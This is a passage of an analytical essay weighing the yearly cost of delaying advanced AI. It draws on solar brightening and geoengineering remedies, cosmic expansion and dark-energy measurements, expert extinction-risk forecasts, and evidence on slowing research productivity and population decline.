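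In *Novacene*, Lovelock writes that electronic life "alone can guide Gaia through the astronomical crises now imminent" (quoted in *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene*). The argument from the Sun depends on this claim that people can't manage without AI. The line sounds urgent, but he seems to mean "imminent" on a planet's timescale, since he told Powell that Earth's prospects were poor "astronomically speaking". Elsewhere he assumes that people will already be at work, saying in an interview with BBC Science Focus that the cyborgs would have to "join us in the project to keep the planet cool".

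He did worry that, on a shorter timescale, a warmer Earth would recover less well from an asteroid or a supervolcano. His remedy was to stop burning carbon fuels and rely on nuclear power, and he added, "I think we have time."

### Shading the Earth or moving it

The most developed remedy is a sunshade at L1, a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun, where the gravity of the two bodies lets an object keep pace with Earth. *A Zero-Radiation Pressure Sunshade for Supporting Climate Change Mitigation* (Borgue and Hein, 2021) describes a design that uses a swarm of thin reflecting sheets. The sheets would cover about 2.6 million square kilometres in total, slightly less than the area of Argentina, and block 1.7 percent of sunlight.

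They had present-day global warming in mind, but according to the formula above, the same shade would cancel the Sun's brightening for about 200 million years. After that, the shade would have to grow. Keeping sunlight at its present strength would mean blocking another 8.4 percent every billion years, or about 15 percent after 1.8 billion years, which would take a shade roughly nine times as large.

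A shade like this should prevent starvation as well as overheating, because stronger sunlight causes both. Ozaki and Reinhard tested something similar by rerunning their model with the Sun held at constant brightness, and the long decline in oxygen disappeared.

Borgue and Hein think engineers could develop the technology within 10 to 15 years and install the shade over another ten, with hundreds of rocket launches a year. This is probably optimistic, because nobody has yet made the layered material they want, although its ingredients exist separately. Their design weighs about 620,000 tonnes, while the lightest earlier one weighs 20 million tonnes and would cost at least a trillion dollars to launch. But even if their schedule is too short by a factor of a thousand, the job would take about 25,000 years. The obstacles are materials and launch costs, which engineers are working on without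 waiting for advanced AI. *Deflective Sunshades* (2026), for example, proposes a design in aluminium, which spacecraft builders already use widely.

Maintaining the shade may be the harder part. If a shade that blocked 15 percent of sunlight failed, the light reaching the Earth would jump by nearly 18 percent. People would have to maintain it for hundreds of millions of years, and no institution has lasted more than a tiny fraction of that time. Advanced AI may be the only thing reliable enough for the job, but that is a reason to have it before the shade becomes essential, which is a very long way off. If the worry is that civilisation will collapse long before then, the danger is whatever would cause the collapse, not the Sun.

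Moving the Earth would avoid the need for a shade. Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams (2001) describe a method in *Astronomical engineering*. A large asteroid or icy body, about 100 kilometres across, would pass just in front of the Earth in its orbit. The object's gravity would pull the planet forward and widen its orbit slightly. The object would lose energy and regain it by flying past Jupiter before the next pass. About a million passes, one every 6,000 years on average, would move the Earth to one and a half times its present distance from the Sun. There it could stay habitable for up to five billion years longer than in its present orbit.

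The three researchers, who never mention AI, call the general problem "almost alarmingly feasible" and only "moderately beyond current technical capabilities". They rely on the same gravity assists that steered the Galileo and Cassini probes. Each pass must be timed to within 10 to 100 seconds, and a collision would kill everything larger than bacteria. The Earth would probably also lose the Moon unless some of the passes were used to move it too.

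This remedy comes closest to justifying an early start, because the work continues as long as the Sun keeps brightening. But starting 6,000 years late would mean missing only one pass in a million, and later generations could make up for it by scheduling passes more often or using several objects.

In *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, Harry (2026) considers ways to keep Earth habitable for longer. One is to remove gas from the Sun so that it burns more slowly, which in his simulation keeps Earth in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. Another is to combine artificial sunlight with a shade large enough to block out the Sun once it becomes a red giant. The shade would hang from a tether, which drones could build from material mined on the dwarf planet Ceres. He estimates that the work would take about 50 years if the drones copied themselves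 and doubled their output every year.

Harry's drones come closest to needing advanced AI, since they would have to mine, manufacture and reproduce far from any human supervisor. Perhaps nobody can build such machines without it. But 1.8 billion years is 36 million times as long as a 50-year job, and Harry expects future engineers to have "aeons" to refine and test the shade. Advanced AI would very likely make all of these projects cheaper and quicker, but that doesn't show people could never finish them without it.

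### What a year's delay costs

Suppose Earth will remain habitable for another 1.35 billion years, and that building advanced AI and then protecting the Earth takes a million years. That would leave 1.349 billion years to spare, so waiting one year, or a thousand, would still leave enough time to finish before the limit.

The yearly loss from delay, c, is above zero only if we make assumptions that favour haste. Suppose that humanity ends at the habitability limit whatever it does, and that only the years with advanced AI count, all equally. Delaying AI by a year then loses one year out of about 1.8 billion, so c is about 6 parts in 10 billion.

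Someone who has no idea how long it will take to protect the Earth might consider every length of time from zero to 1.8 billion years equally likely. For that person, the chance that a one-year delay would make the work finish too late is also about 6 in 10 billion. Anyone who takes the engineering estimates seriously should put the chance lower, because those estimates make it very unlikely that the work will take almost the whole period.

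The shortest estimate of the habitability limit, 100 million years, raises c to one part in 100 million. If the limit is 1.8 billion years, an extra year of safety work that lowered the transition risk by one chance in a million would gain about 1,800 times as much as the delay would lose.

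## Cosmology: how fast reachable galaxies and energy are lost

The Sun's brightening sets a distant deadline, but the expansion of the universe already moves a few more galaxies permanently out of reach every year. This loss is real, as those who cite it to call for AI as soon as possible say, but it amounts to about 2 parts in 10 billion of what remains each year.

### Why galaxies move out of reach

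The space between galaxies is stretching, so they move apart, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Stretching alone doesn't have to put anything out of reach. An ant walking along a rubber rope that stretches at a steady speed will eventually reach the end, however slowly it walks. But the stretching is speeding up. Astronomers discovered this in the late 1990s, and they call whatever causes it dark energy. In the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, dark energy keeps the same density as space grows while matter thins out. Dark energy therefore increasingly dominates, and distances between galaxies eventually double every 12 billion years.

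Imagine a light signal crossing a map of the universe as it is today. If distances doubled every 12 billion years from now on, the signal would cross 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years. By then real distances would be twice those on the map, so in the next 12 billion years it would cross only half as much of the map, and then half as much again. The total, 8.7 + 4.3 + 2.2 and so on, never exceeds 17.3 billion light years. In general, the limit in light years is

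R = ∫ dt / a(t)

where a(t) is how far space has stretched by time t compared with today, and the sum runs from now to the end of time.

The actual limit is slightly smaller, because the density of matter still keeps the expansion rate above its final value. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts it at 16.5 billion light years. A light-speed signal sent from here today could eventually reach anything within that distance, a region Ord calls the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those we can observe. The figure has been fairly stable, since *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić and colleagues) used older measurements and found a limit of about 15.5 billion light years.

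Galaxies more than 14.4 billion light years away recede faster than light, but a signal can still reach some of them because expansion carries the signal along too. Others are already out of reach but still visible, because the light we see left them billions of years ago. According to *The Expanding Universe* (Davis, 2026), galaxies now passing out of reach have a redshift of about 1.8, so their light has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength.

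### The share lost each year

A signal sent a year later reaches about one light year less far, so the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of volume lost is three times the share of radius lost:

3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 parts in 10 billion, or 1 part in 5.5 billion

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rounds this to "about one part in five billion", or 2 parts in 10 billion. He also estimates that about 3 out of 20 billion galaxies become unreachable each year, which is only 1.5 parts in 10 billion. The two figures differ because of rounding, as his unrounded estimate was 17.5 billion galaxies, which gives a loss of about 3.2 a year. Two parts in 10 billion is a fair round figure, though it slightly strengthens the case for haste.

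| Delay in setting out | Share of galaxies lost (Ord's estimates) | Galaxies still within reach, out of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 19.996 billion |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 19.96 billion |
| 100 million years | 2% | 19.6 billion |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 16 billion |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 4 billion |
| 150 billion years | Nearly all | About 55 |

The 55 galaxies in the last row are the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way. Gravity holds them together, so expansion never separates them. A treaty that delayed departure by fifty years, which is on the scale of policies people actually propose, would lose about 1 part in 100 million of the reachable galaxies.

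Using 2 parts in 10 billion as c, the yearly loss from delay, also assumes that a year's delay in advanced AI postpones the first launch by a full year. That may be too pessimistic, because some of the lost time may not matter if the ships take thousands of years to develop or humanity decides to wait for better ones.

We also have to assume that the future's value is proportional to the number of galaxies reached, which physics can't establish. Even the physical rate of loss can feel very different depending on how it is described. Ord points out that losing 3 galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second, but he argues that we should be guided by the relative loss. His choice of measure is a moral judgment, as is Bostrom's conversion of such losses into lives lost per second.

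Other moral assumptions mostly lower the figure. If a civilisation with 10 billion galaxies would be nearly as good as one with 20 billion, losing a few at the edge removes a smaller share of the value than of the galaxies. The share lost to expansion alone could be much above 2 parts in 10 billion only if the outermost galaxies were worth more than the average one. They are probably worth less, because travellers would reach them last, after many of their stars had burnt out.

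### Stars burning fuel

Galaxies that stay within reach also lose energy, because their stars keep shining into empty space. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so each year of delay wastes about 1 part in 10 billion of its light. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years and waste a much smaller share each year. If a civilisation could use only starlight, and every star wasted it at the Sun's rate, the total loss would rise from 2 parts in 10 billion a year to 3.

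The true increase is probably much smaller. Ord calculates that stars release less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light over their whole lives. Matter spiralling into a black hole turns 5.7 percent of its mass into light, so a civilisation that could use this process would get far more energy from a star's material than the star gives off by shining, and the starlight wasted before the civilisation arrived would hardly matter. Nobody knows whether engineering on that scale is possible.

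### Slower spacecraft

Nothing with mass can travel at the speed of light, so ships would reach only part of the affectable universe. A fleet that averaged 10 percent of light speed would get a tenth as far as light and reach a thousandth of the volume, or about 20 million galaxies.

The share of reachable galaxies lost each year stays the same, however. The fleet's limit would be 1.65 billion light years and would shrink by a tenth of a light year each year, the same ratio as before. The fleet would lose about one galaxy every 300 years instead of 3 a year. Ord finds that the yearly share is the same for speeds from 2 to 100 percent of light speed. Below about 0.2 percent, a ship may never escape the Milky Way, in which case the loss of other galaxies wouldn't affect its builders.

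The number of galaxies a civilisation can reach depends far more on its travel speed than on its launch date. Travelling at 11 percent of light speed instead of 10 would increase that number by a third, enough to make up for a delay of more than a billion years. A civilisation that wants to reach as many galaxies as possible should therefore be willing to wait a long time for even slightly faster spacecraft.

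### Whether dark energy is fading

Whether a limit exists depends on how dark energy will behave. Physicists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. In ΛCDM, w is always exactly −1.

Suppose instead that w stays constant at a value above −1. Once dark energy dominates, space grows as tⁿ, where t is time and n = 2 / (3 × (1 + w)). The sum for R is finite only if n is greater than 1, which requires w to be below −1/3. The expansion accelerates under the same condition, so this limit, which cosmologists call the future event horizon, "exists only in an accelerating universe" (*Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2*, 2026). If w is above −1/3, a signal can eventually reach any galaxy. If w is below −1, space eventually stretches so fast that it tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms, an outcome called the Big Rip.

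Evidence that w is changing comes mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies with a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred spacing between galaxies, and astronomers use that spacing as a ruler to measure how fast space has expanded at different times. In *DESI DR2 Results II*, Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) measured this spacing using more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. When they added data on the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, a model with changing dark energy fitted better than ΛCDM by 3.1 sigma. Adding supernovae, exploding stars used to measure distances, gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on which supernova catalogue they used. Chance alone would produce a 3-sigma result about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually want 5 sigma before announcing a discovery.

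The case for changing dark energy has weakened a little in 2026. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) adds measurements from distant hydrogen gas, which lower the preference for it from 3.1 to 2.7 sigma. With supernovae included, the preference is 3.2 sigma. *Supernovae Unite* (2026) combines two large catalogues into one of 2,884 supernovae and reports 3.3 sigma. But its Bayesian test, which penalises the changing model for being more flexible, shows only a weak preference.

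Efstathiou (2026), in *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations*, argues that small measurement errors could explain all of the apparent evidence for changing dark energy. Using only DESI and the Unite supernovae, he finds a 1.6 sigma preference for it. A smaller catalogue gives 2.0 sigma, which drops to 0.25 when he leaves out its nearest supernovae. Most of those came from a different survey, so a slight mismatch in brightness between the surveys could look like changing dark energy. Astronomers would have to rule out mismatches of about 1 percent to be sure the effect is real. He also lists possible errors in the microwave background data and sees no compelling reason yet to abandon ΛCDM.

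Other cosmologists find the evidence more persuasive. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans said in Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) that she was "very convinced" the universe may be expanding differently than expected. The final results of a separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, also don't quite fit the leading theory, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

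If dark energy is fading, the limit on what humanity can reach may disappear. In the best fit from the Unite catalogue, w is about −0.86 today and rising. If the same formula holds in the future, the expansion would stop accelerating in roughly 10 billion years, when distances are about 1.8 times as large as now. This is a weak prediction because the formula only summarises past data, but some physical models behave similarly. *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (2025) fits the data with a model in which acceleration is temporary. Some string theorists conjecture that no consistent theory of quantum gravity allows a permanent event horizon, as *Dark energy from string theory* (2026) explains.

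If space kept expanding but the expansion permanently stopped accelerating, no galaxy would ever become permanently unreachable, though a late start would still waste starlight. Ord doubts that this would give a civilisation unlimited resources, because most matter may decay before anyone arrives and other civilisations would claim some of the rest.

Dark energy could also turn negative and pull everything back together in a Big Crunch. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) gives a 93.8 percent probability of a negative value in one model, though that figure depends on the model and its starting assumptions. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) uses another model and finds a total lifespan of 33 billion years, of which about 19 billion remain. Schilling calls a Big Crunch a remote possibility.

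Even a Big Crunch wouldn't create urgency. Suppose the value of the future depends on how many galaxies people reach and how long they can use each one. If we ignore the stretching of space, the number of galaxies grows with the cube of the time left, so the total value grows with the fourth power. A year's delay then loses about 4 parts in 19 billion of that value, which is again roughly 2 parts in 10 billion. A Big Rip in the near future would increase the loss, but DESI's best fit has w above −1 today, which gives no reason to expect one.

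### Rival civilisations

Aliens might claim galaxies before humanity gets to them. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Robin Hanson and colleagues model what they call "grabby aliens", civilisations that expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy.

If intelligent life has to pass through several very unlikely steps, most of it should appear far in the future, on planets that stay habitable much longer than Earth. Humans would then be surprisingly early. To explain this, Hanson and colleagues suggest a model in which expanding aliens eventually fill the universe and prevent new civilisations from arising. Any civilisation that sees an apparently empty universe must therefore have appeared before the aliens filled it.

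This could turn the slow loss of galaxies into a race. Suppose rivals are approaching from every side at the same speed as humanity expands, and the two frontiers would meet N years after humanity sets out. If humanity leaves a year later, the frontiers meet half a year's travel closer to home. Ignoring the stretching of space, the share of territory lost is

3 / (2 × N)

If the frontiers would meet after a billion years, a year's delay loses 15 parts in 10 billion, over seven times the loss from expansion. If they would meet after 100 million years, it loses 150 parts in 10 billion. The annual loss would reach one part in a million only if humanity were 1.5 million years from meeting its rivals, which is less time than light takes to reach us from the nearest large galaxy.

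Nobody knows N, and the fact that we see no aliens is only limited evidence about it. Ord shows that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light would stay invisible from Earth until it had come halfway here, because light from the start of its expansion would not reach us before then. A faster one would give us even less warning. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that machines might spread without doing anything bright enough for us to notice.

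There may be another explanation for why humans seem to have appeared so early, the puzzle behind the model. Hanson and colleagues concede that humans wouldn't be implausibly early if life needed fewer than two hard steps and planets stayed habitable for only a fairly short time. Galaxies that go to aliens also aren't necessarily wasted. On the impersonal view, a galaxy full of flourishing aliens could be as good as one full of flourishing humans, so losing galaxies to aliens would matter only if humanity would use them better.

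### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilisation might even do better by leaving its energy unused for a very long time. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed this in 2017 as the aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer equivalent of hibernation. It offers an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens, by suggesting that they may be dormant until the universe gets colder.

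The reasoning comes from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information takes at least

E = kT × ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. A colder computer can therefore erase more bits with the same energy. The microwave background now keeps space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as space stretches. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years it will be a trillion times colder, so the same energy could pay for a trillion times as much computation. After about 1.4 trillion years the temperature stops falling, at around 10⁻³⁰ degrees, because the event horizon gives off a faint radiation of its own. He cautions that no hardware may work at such temperatures.

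Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel raised a serious objection in 2019, arguing that waiting brings no such gain. The hypothesis assumes that a computer can get rid of the disorder it produces only by dumping it into the background radiation. But the universe today contains huge amounts of matter far from its most disordered state, and a computer can transfer its disorder there instead, one bit for every bit it erases. This rate doesn't depend on the background temperature, so a civilisation can do it just as well now as in a trillion years.

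Neither side's argument greatly changes how much is lost by delay. A civilisation that planned to sleep for a trillion years would still have to collect its galaxies first, because the Local Group loses contact with all other galaxies after about 150 billion years. It would lose the same 2 parts in 10 billion for each year it set out late. If Bennett, Hanson and Riedel are right, it could start computing as soon as it arrived, so the starlight wasted before then would also be a loss, though probably a much smaller one.

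## Extinction risk without AI: the fossil record and expert forecasts

Waiting for advanced AI could still be dangerous if something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year would mean an expected loss about 500,000 times as large as the loss from galaxies moving out of reach each year. The risk from natural disasters is almost certainly below 1 in 10,000 a year. The risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics may be higher, but the evidence about them is much weaker.

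### How long humans have survived

Nobody can measure directly how often *Homo sapiens* goes extinct, and any list of known natural dangers would leave out the unknown ones. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoid both problems by starting from how long humans have already lasted. If μ is the yearly risk of natural extinction, the chance of surviving for t years is

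P = e^(−μt)

Fossils from Ethiopia show that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. At a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the researchers are almost certain that the risk is lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 1 in 10, so they conclude with less confidence that the risk is below that too.

If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the second bound falls to 1 in 870,000. This figure is less reliable because the genus survived while several of its species died out.

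The bounds fit what is known about other species. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species a year, which gives each species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year. Human-like species typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Asteroids more than 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years, and mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years.

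Large volcanic eruptions are harder to dismiss as an extinction risk because, by one estimate, a supervolcano erupts every 17,000 years, which is close to the loosest bound. But people survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

A more basic objection is that only survivors can study their own past. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, every species that dates its fossils will find a long history of survival, however dangerous its world. The record might then reflect luck rather than a low risk of extinction.

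Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer by modelling how long a species takes to develop science. If extinction usually comes within about 1,000 years and science usually takes a million, nearly all species die out before developing it. The few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their history is short. Humans have a long history, which is evidence against a high extinction risk. When science depends on a single chance step, allowing for this bias changes the bounds on that risk by less than a factor of two.

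The answer fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, because then we can learn nothing from a long record. The researchers consider this implausible, partly because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. This is some evidence that development could have gone faster, though art is very different from science.

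The bounds also assume that natural dangers haven't become worse. The risk researcher Seth Baum points out that modern civilisation has weaknesses that earlier humans did not (an objection discussed in *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins 2025). An eruption that hunter-gatherers survived might destroy the trade and farming that billions of people now depend on. But a collapse would count as an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent or killed nearly everyone. Natural disease would carry a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the loosest bound allows.

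### Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

The same method is almost useless for dangers people created recently. Applied to the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons, it gives an upper bound of nearly 3 percent a year, which rules out very little. Estimates of these risks therefore depend mostly on judgment.

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that engineered pandemics cause an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 30. He gave 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He gave 1 in 30 to unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 to a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and permanent dystopias. Together with the small natural risks, these come to about 9 percent, and more than half of that comes from the unforeseen and mixed groups.

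Ord wrote that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA is surprised that Ord claimed even that much precision and thinks some of the figures could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It involved 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants wrote down their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts. Nobody could check the long-range answers in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers paid participants partly for predicting each other's forecasts.

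The median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The forecasts defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views.

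The table converts these estimates to yearly rates, assuming that the risk stays constant. A total risk P over T years becomes 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T) a year, where T is 100 for Ord and 78 for the tournament. The tournament figures come from Hadshar's summary, Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the institute's post on nuclear risk.

| Hazard | Who | Estimate | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
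| Natural causes | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, almost certain | Upper bound | Below 1 in 14,000 |
| Natural causes | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, likely | Upper bound | Below 1 in 87,000 |
| Natural causes | Ord | 0.01% in a century | 1 in 1 million |
| Natural causes | Superforecasters | 0.0043% by 2100 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Nuclear war | Ord | 0.1% in a century | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclear war | Tournament experts | 0.55% by 2100 | 1 in 14,000 |
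| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 0.074% by 2100 | 1 in 105,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | Ord | 3.3% in a century | 1 in 3,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | Tournament experts | 1% by 2100 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Engineered pandemics | Superforecasters | 0.01% by 2100 | 1 in 780,000 |
| Everything except AI | Ord | About 9% in a century | 1 in 1,100 |
| Everything except AI | Tournament experts | About 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 |
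| Everything except AI | Superforecasters | About 0.6% by 2100 | 1 in 13,000 |

The last three rows are rough estimates. Ord's row combines his separate figures, and the other two are the median total forecast minus the median forecast for AI. Ord's figures also cover any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, while the tournament's forecasts cover only extinction.

If advanced AI would remove all of this background hazard, a two-year delay would reduce the expected future by about 0.18 percent on Ord's figures and 0.015 percent on the superforecasters'. A fifty-year treaty would reduce it by about 4.5 percent and 0.4 percent, respectively. So a delay of a year or two has to improve safety only slightly to be worthwhile, but a delay of decades has to improve it much more if Ord is right.

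### How far to trust the forecasts

The gap between the two groups is widest for engineered pandemics, where the experts' figure is 100 times the superforecasters'. The evidence is also weakest there, because only seven biology experts answered the question in the final survey. The organisers had kept it out of the main tournament because discussing it might have given someone dangerous ideas.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about whether anyone would survive a nuclear catastrophe than about whether one would happen. Experts gave an 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave 4 percent. Compared with the groups' extinction forecasts, these figures suggest that experts expected about one in 15 such catastrophes to end in extinction, while superforecasters expected about one in 54.

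Much of that disagreement is about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. One team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could starve more than five billion people, while another expects much less smoke. Even the worse outcome would leave billions alive. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says there is no known scientific mechanism by which an all-out war with current arsenals could cause extinction. However, he now thinks the risk from nuclear weapons is rising because of the war in Ukraine and a probable new arms race.

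The experts were also more likely to have attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to extinction. About 42 percent had done so, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. Answers can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. Practised forecasters are probably less easily swayed, but the tournament didn't test that.

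Experienced forecasters can disagree enormously even about the near future. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their highest estimate was four million times the lowest, according to figures cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's short-term questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-term risk. Accuracy on short-term questions therefore gives little reason to prefer one group's extinction forecast over another's.

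The superforecasters, however, had badly underestimated AI progress. They gave only a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. If they also underestimated how soon AI could help people make weapons, their estimates for engineered pandemics may be too low.

Newer surveys mostly ask about smaller disasters. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked about the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2045. Experts put it at 5 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent, according to the Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025). Those figures equal yearly chances of about 1 in 400 and 1 in 2,100. But ten million deaths would be about one person in 800 worldwide, so these rates can't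 be used as the yearly risk of extinction.

### Whether AI would make the world safer

It is unclear which of these hazards advanced AI would remove. Ord lists protections against pandemics, including machines that read all the genetic material in a sample to spot new diseases, cleaner indoor air, and ultraviolet light that kills germs. He also notes that several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, while the previous record for any vaccine was ten years. None of these defences requires advanced AI, though it could make them better and cheaper.

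Nuclear war depends more on governments. In the survey described by the Harvard Kennedy School, the most promising policy was a way for several countries to communicate during a crisis, which they could set up now. Advanced AI might help them negotiate, but it might also disturb the balance between nuclear powers. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins list military escalation among the ways AI could lead to catastrophe.

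AI may also make biological weapons easier to build. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If the extinction risk from engineered pandemics rose in the same proportion, the tournament experts' figure would go from 1 in 7,800 a year to about 1 in 1,600.

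A later experiment by the nonprofit Active Site was more reassuring. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with AI models and the internet, 5.2 percent completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The difference could easily be chance. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 before and after seeing the result. The forecasters' median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said it would rise to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the experiment found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The AI models in the experiment dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about today's much more capable ones.

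How a delay affects these risks depends on which AI development it delays. AI could help people build weapons well before it becomes advanced AI in the sense used here. Slowing all AI development would postpone that danger along with the benefits. If a pause began after widely available models could already help people build weapons, the danger would remain, and the pause might hold back defences that better models could provide. Background hazard during the pause would then be higher than the 2022 forecasts suggest, unless governments and companies restricted the dangerous abilities in other ways.

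Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 over the century. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AI that could fully replace human labour arrives by 2070. The median expert put it at 6 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. On each set of figures, all the other hazards combined would take more than a century to match the risk from AI. A delay can avoid only part of the risk from AI, but on Ord's figures a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it avoided a hundredth of that risk.

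## Research and population data: is progress likely to stall?

The argument from stagnation is that progress might stall and leave people living with the same yearly hazard for ten thousand years. A hazard that barely matters over a two-year delay could destroy humanity over that time. The evidence for a slowdown is fairly good. Each researcher now achieves less than in the past, and the world's population will probably start shrinking this century. But progress would take decades, and more likely a century or two, to slow almost to a halt. A delay of a few years is much too short to run into stagnation, though a ban lasting generations might be long enough.

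The argument is that if each advance takes more researchers than the last, and there are fewer people to do the research, progress will nearly stop. Humanity would then be stuck with technology that is dangerous or that it can't sustain. The video series A Happier World gives the example of a world stuck forever with the technology of the 1920s. That world would have run out of fossil fuels and collapsed. Even so, the argument is a reason to hurry only if a stalled civilisation couldn't build advanced AI later.

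### More researchers for the same progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that each advance takes more researchers. The paper treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, or growth per researcher. If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, productivity must be falling.

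Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a computer chip. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has halved roughly every eleven years. They found the same pattern across a range of industries, products and firms. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews their work alongside other evidence and largely agrees.

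The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800, while productivity in the economy has grown no faster than before. The forecaster Eli Lifland accepts the 500-fold figure in his review, *My take on What We Owe the Future*, but doubts the measure of growth because economic statistics barely count free services such as search engines and can take decades to reflect new research. He thinks true progress may have sped up by a factor of 5 to 50. In that case, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 10 to 100, which is still a large drop.

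Progress can continue as ideas get harder to find if research effort grows enough to compensate. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold while the world's population about doubled, because a larger share of people went into the field. That share could keep rising for some time, but it has a limit, so in the long run the number of human researchers can keep growing only if the population does.

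### When the population will peak

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80 percent chance that the world's population will peak this century. Ten years earlier the figure was about 30 percent. In the central projection, reported in IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, the population peaks at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100.

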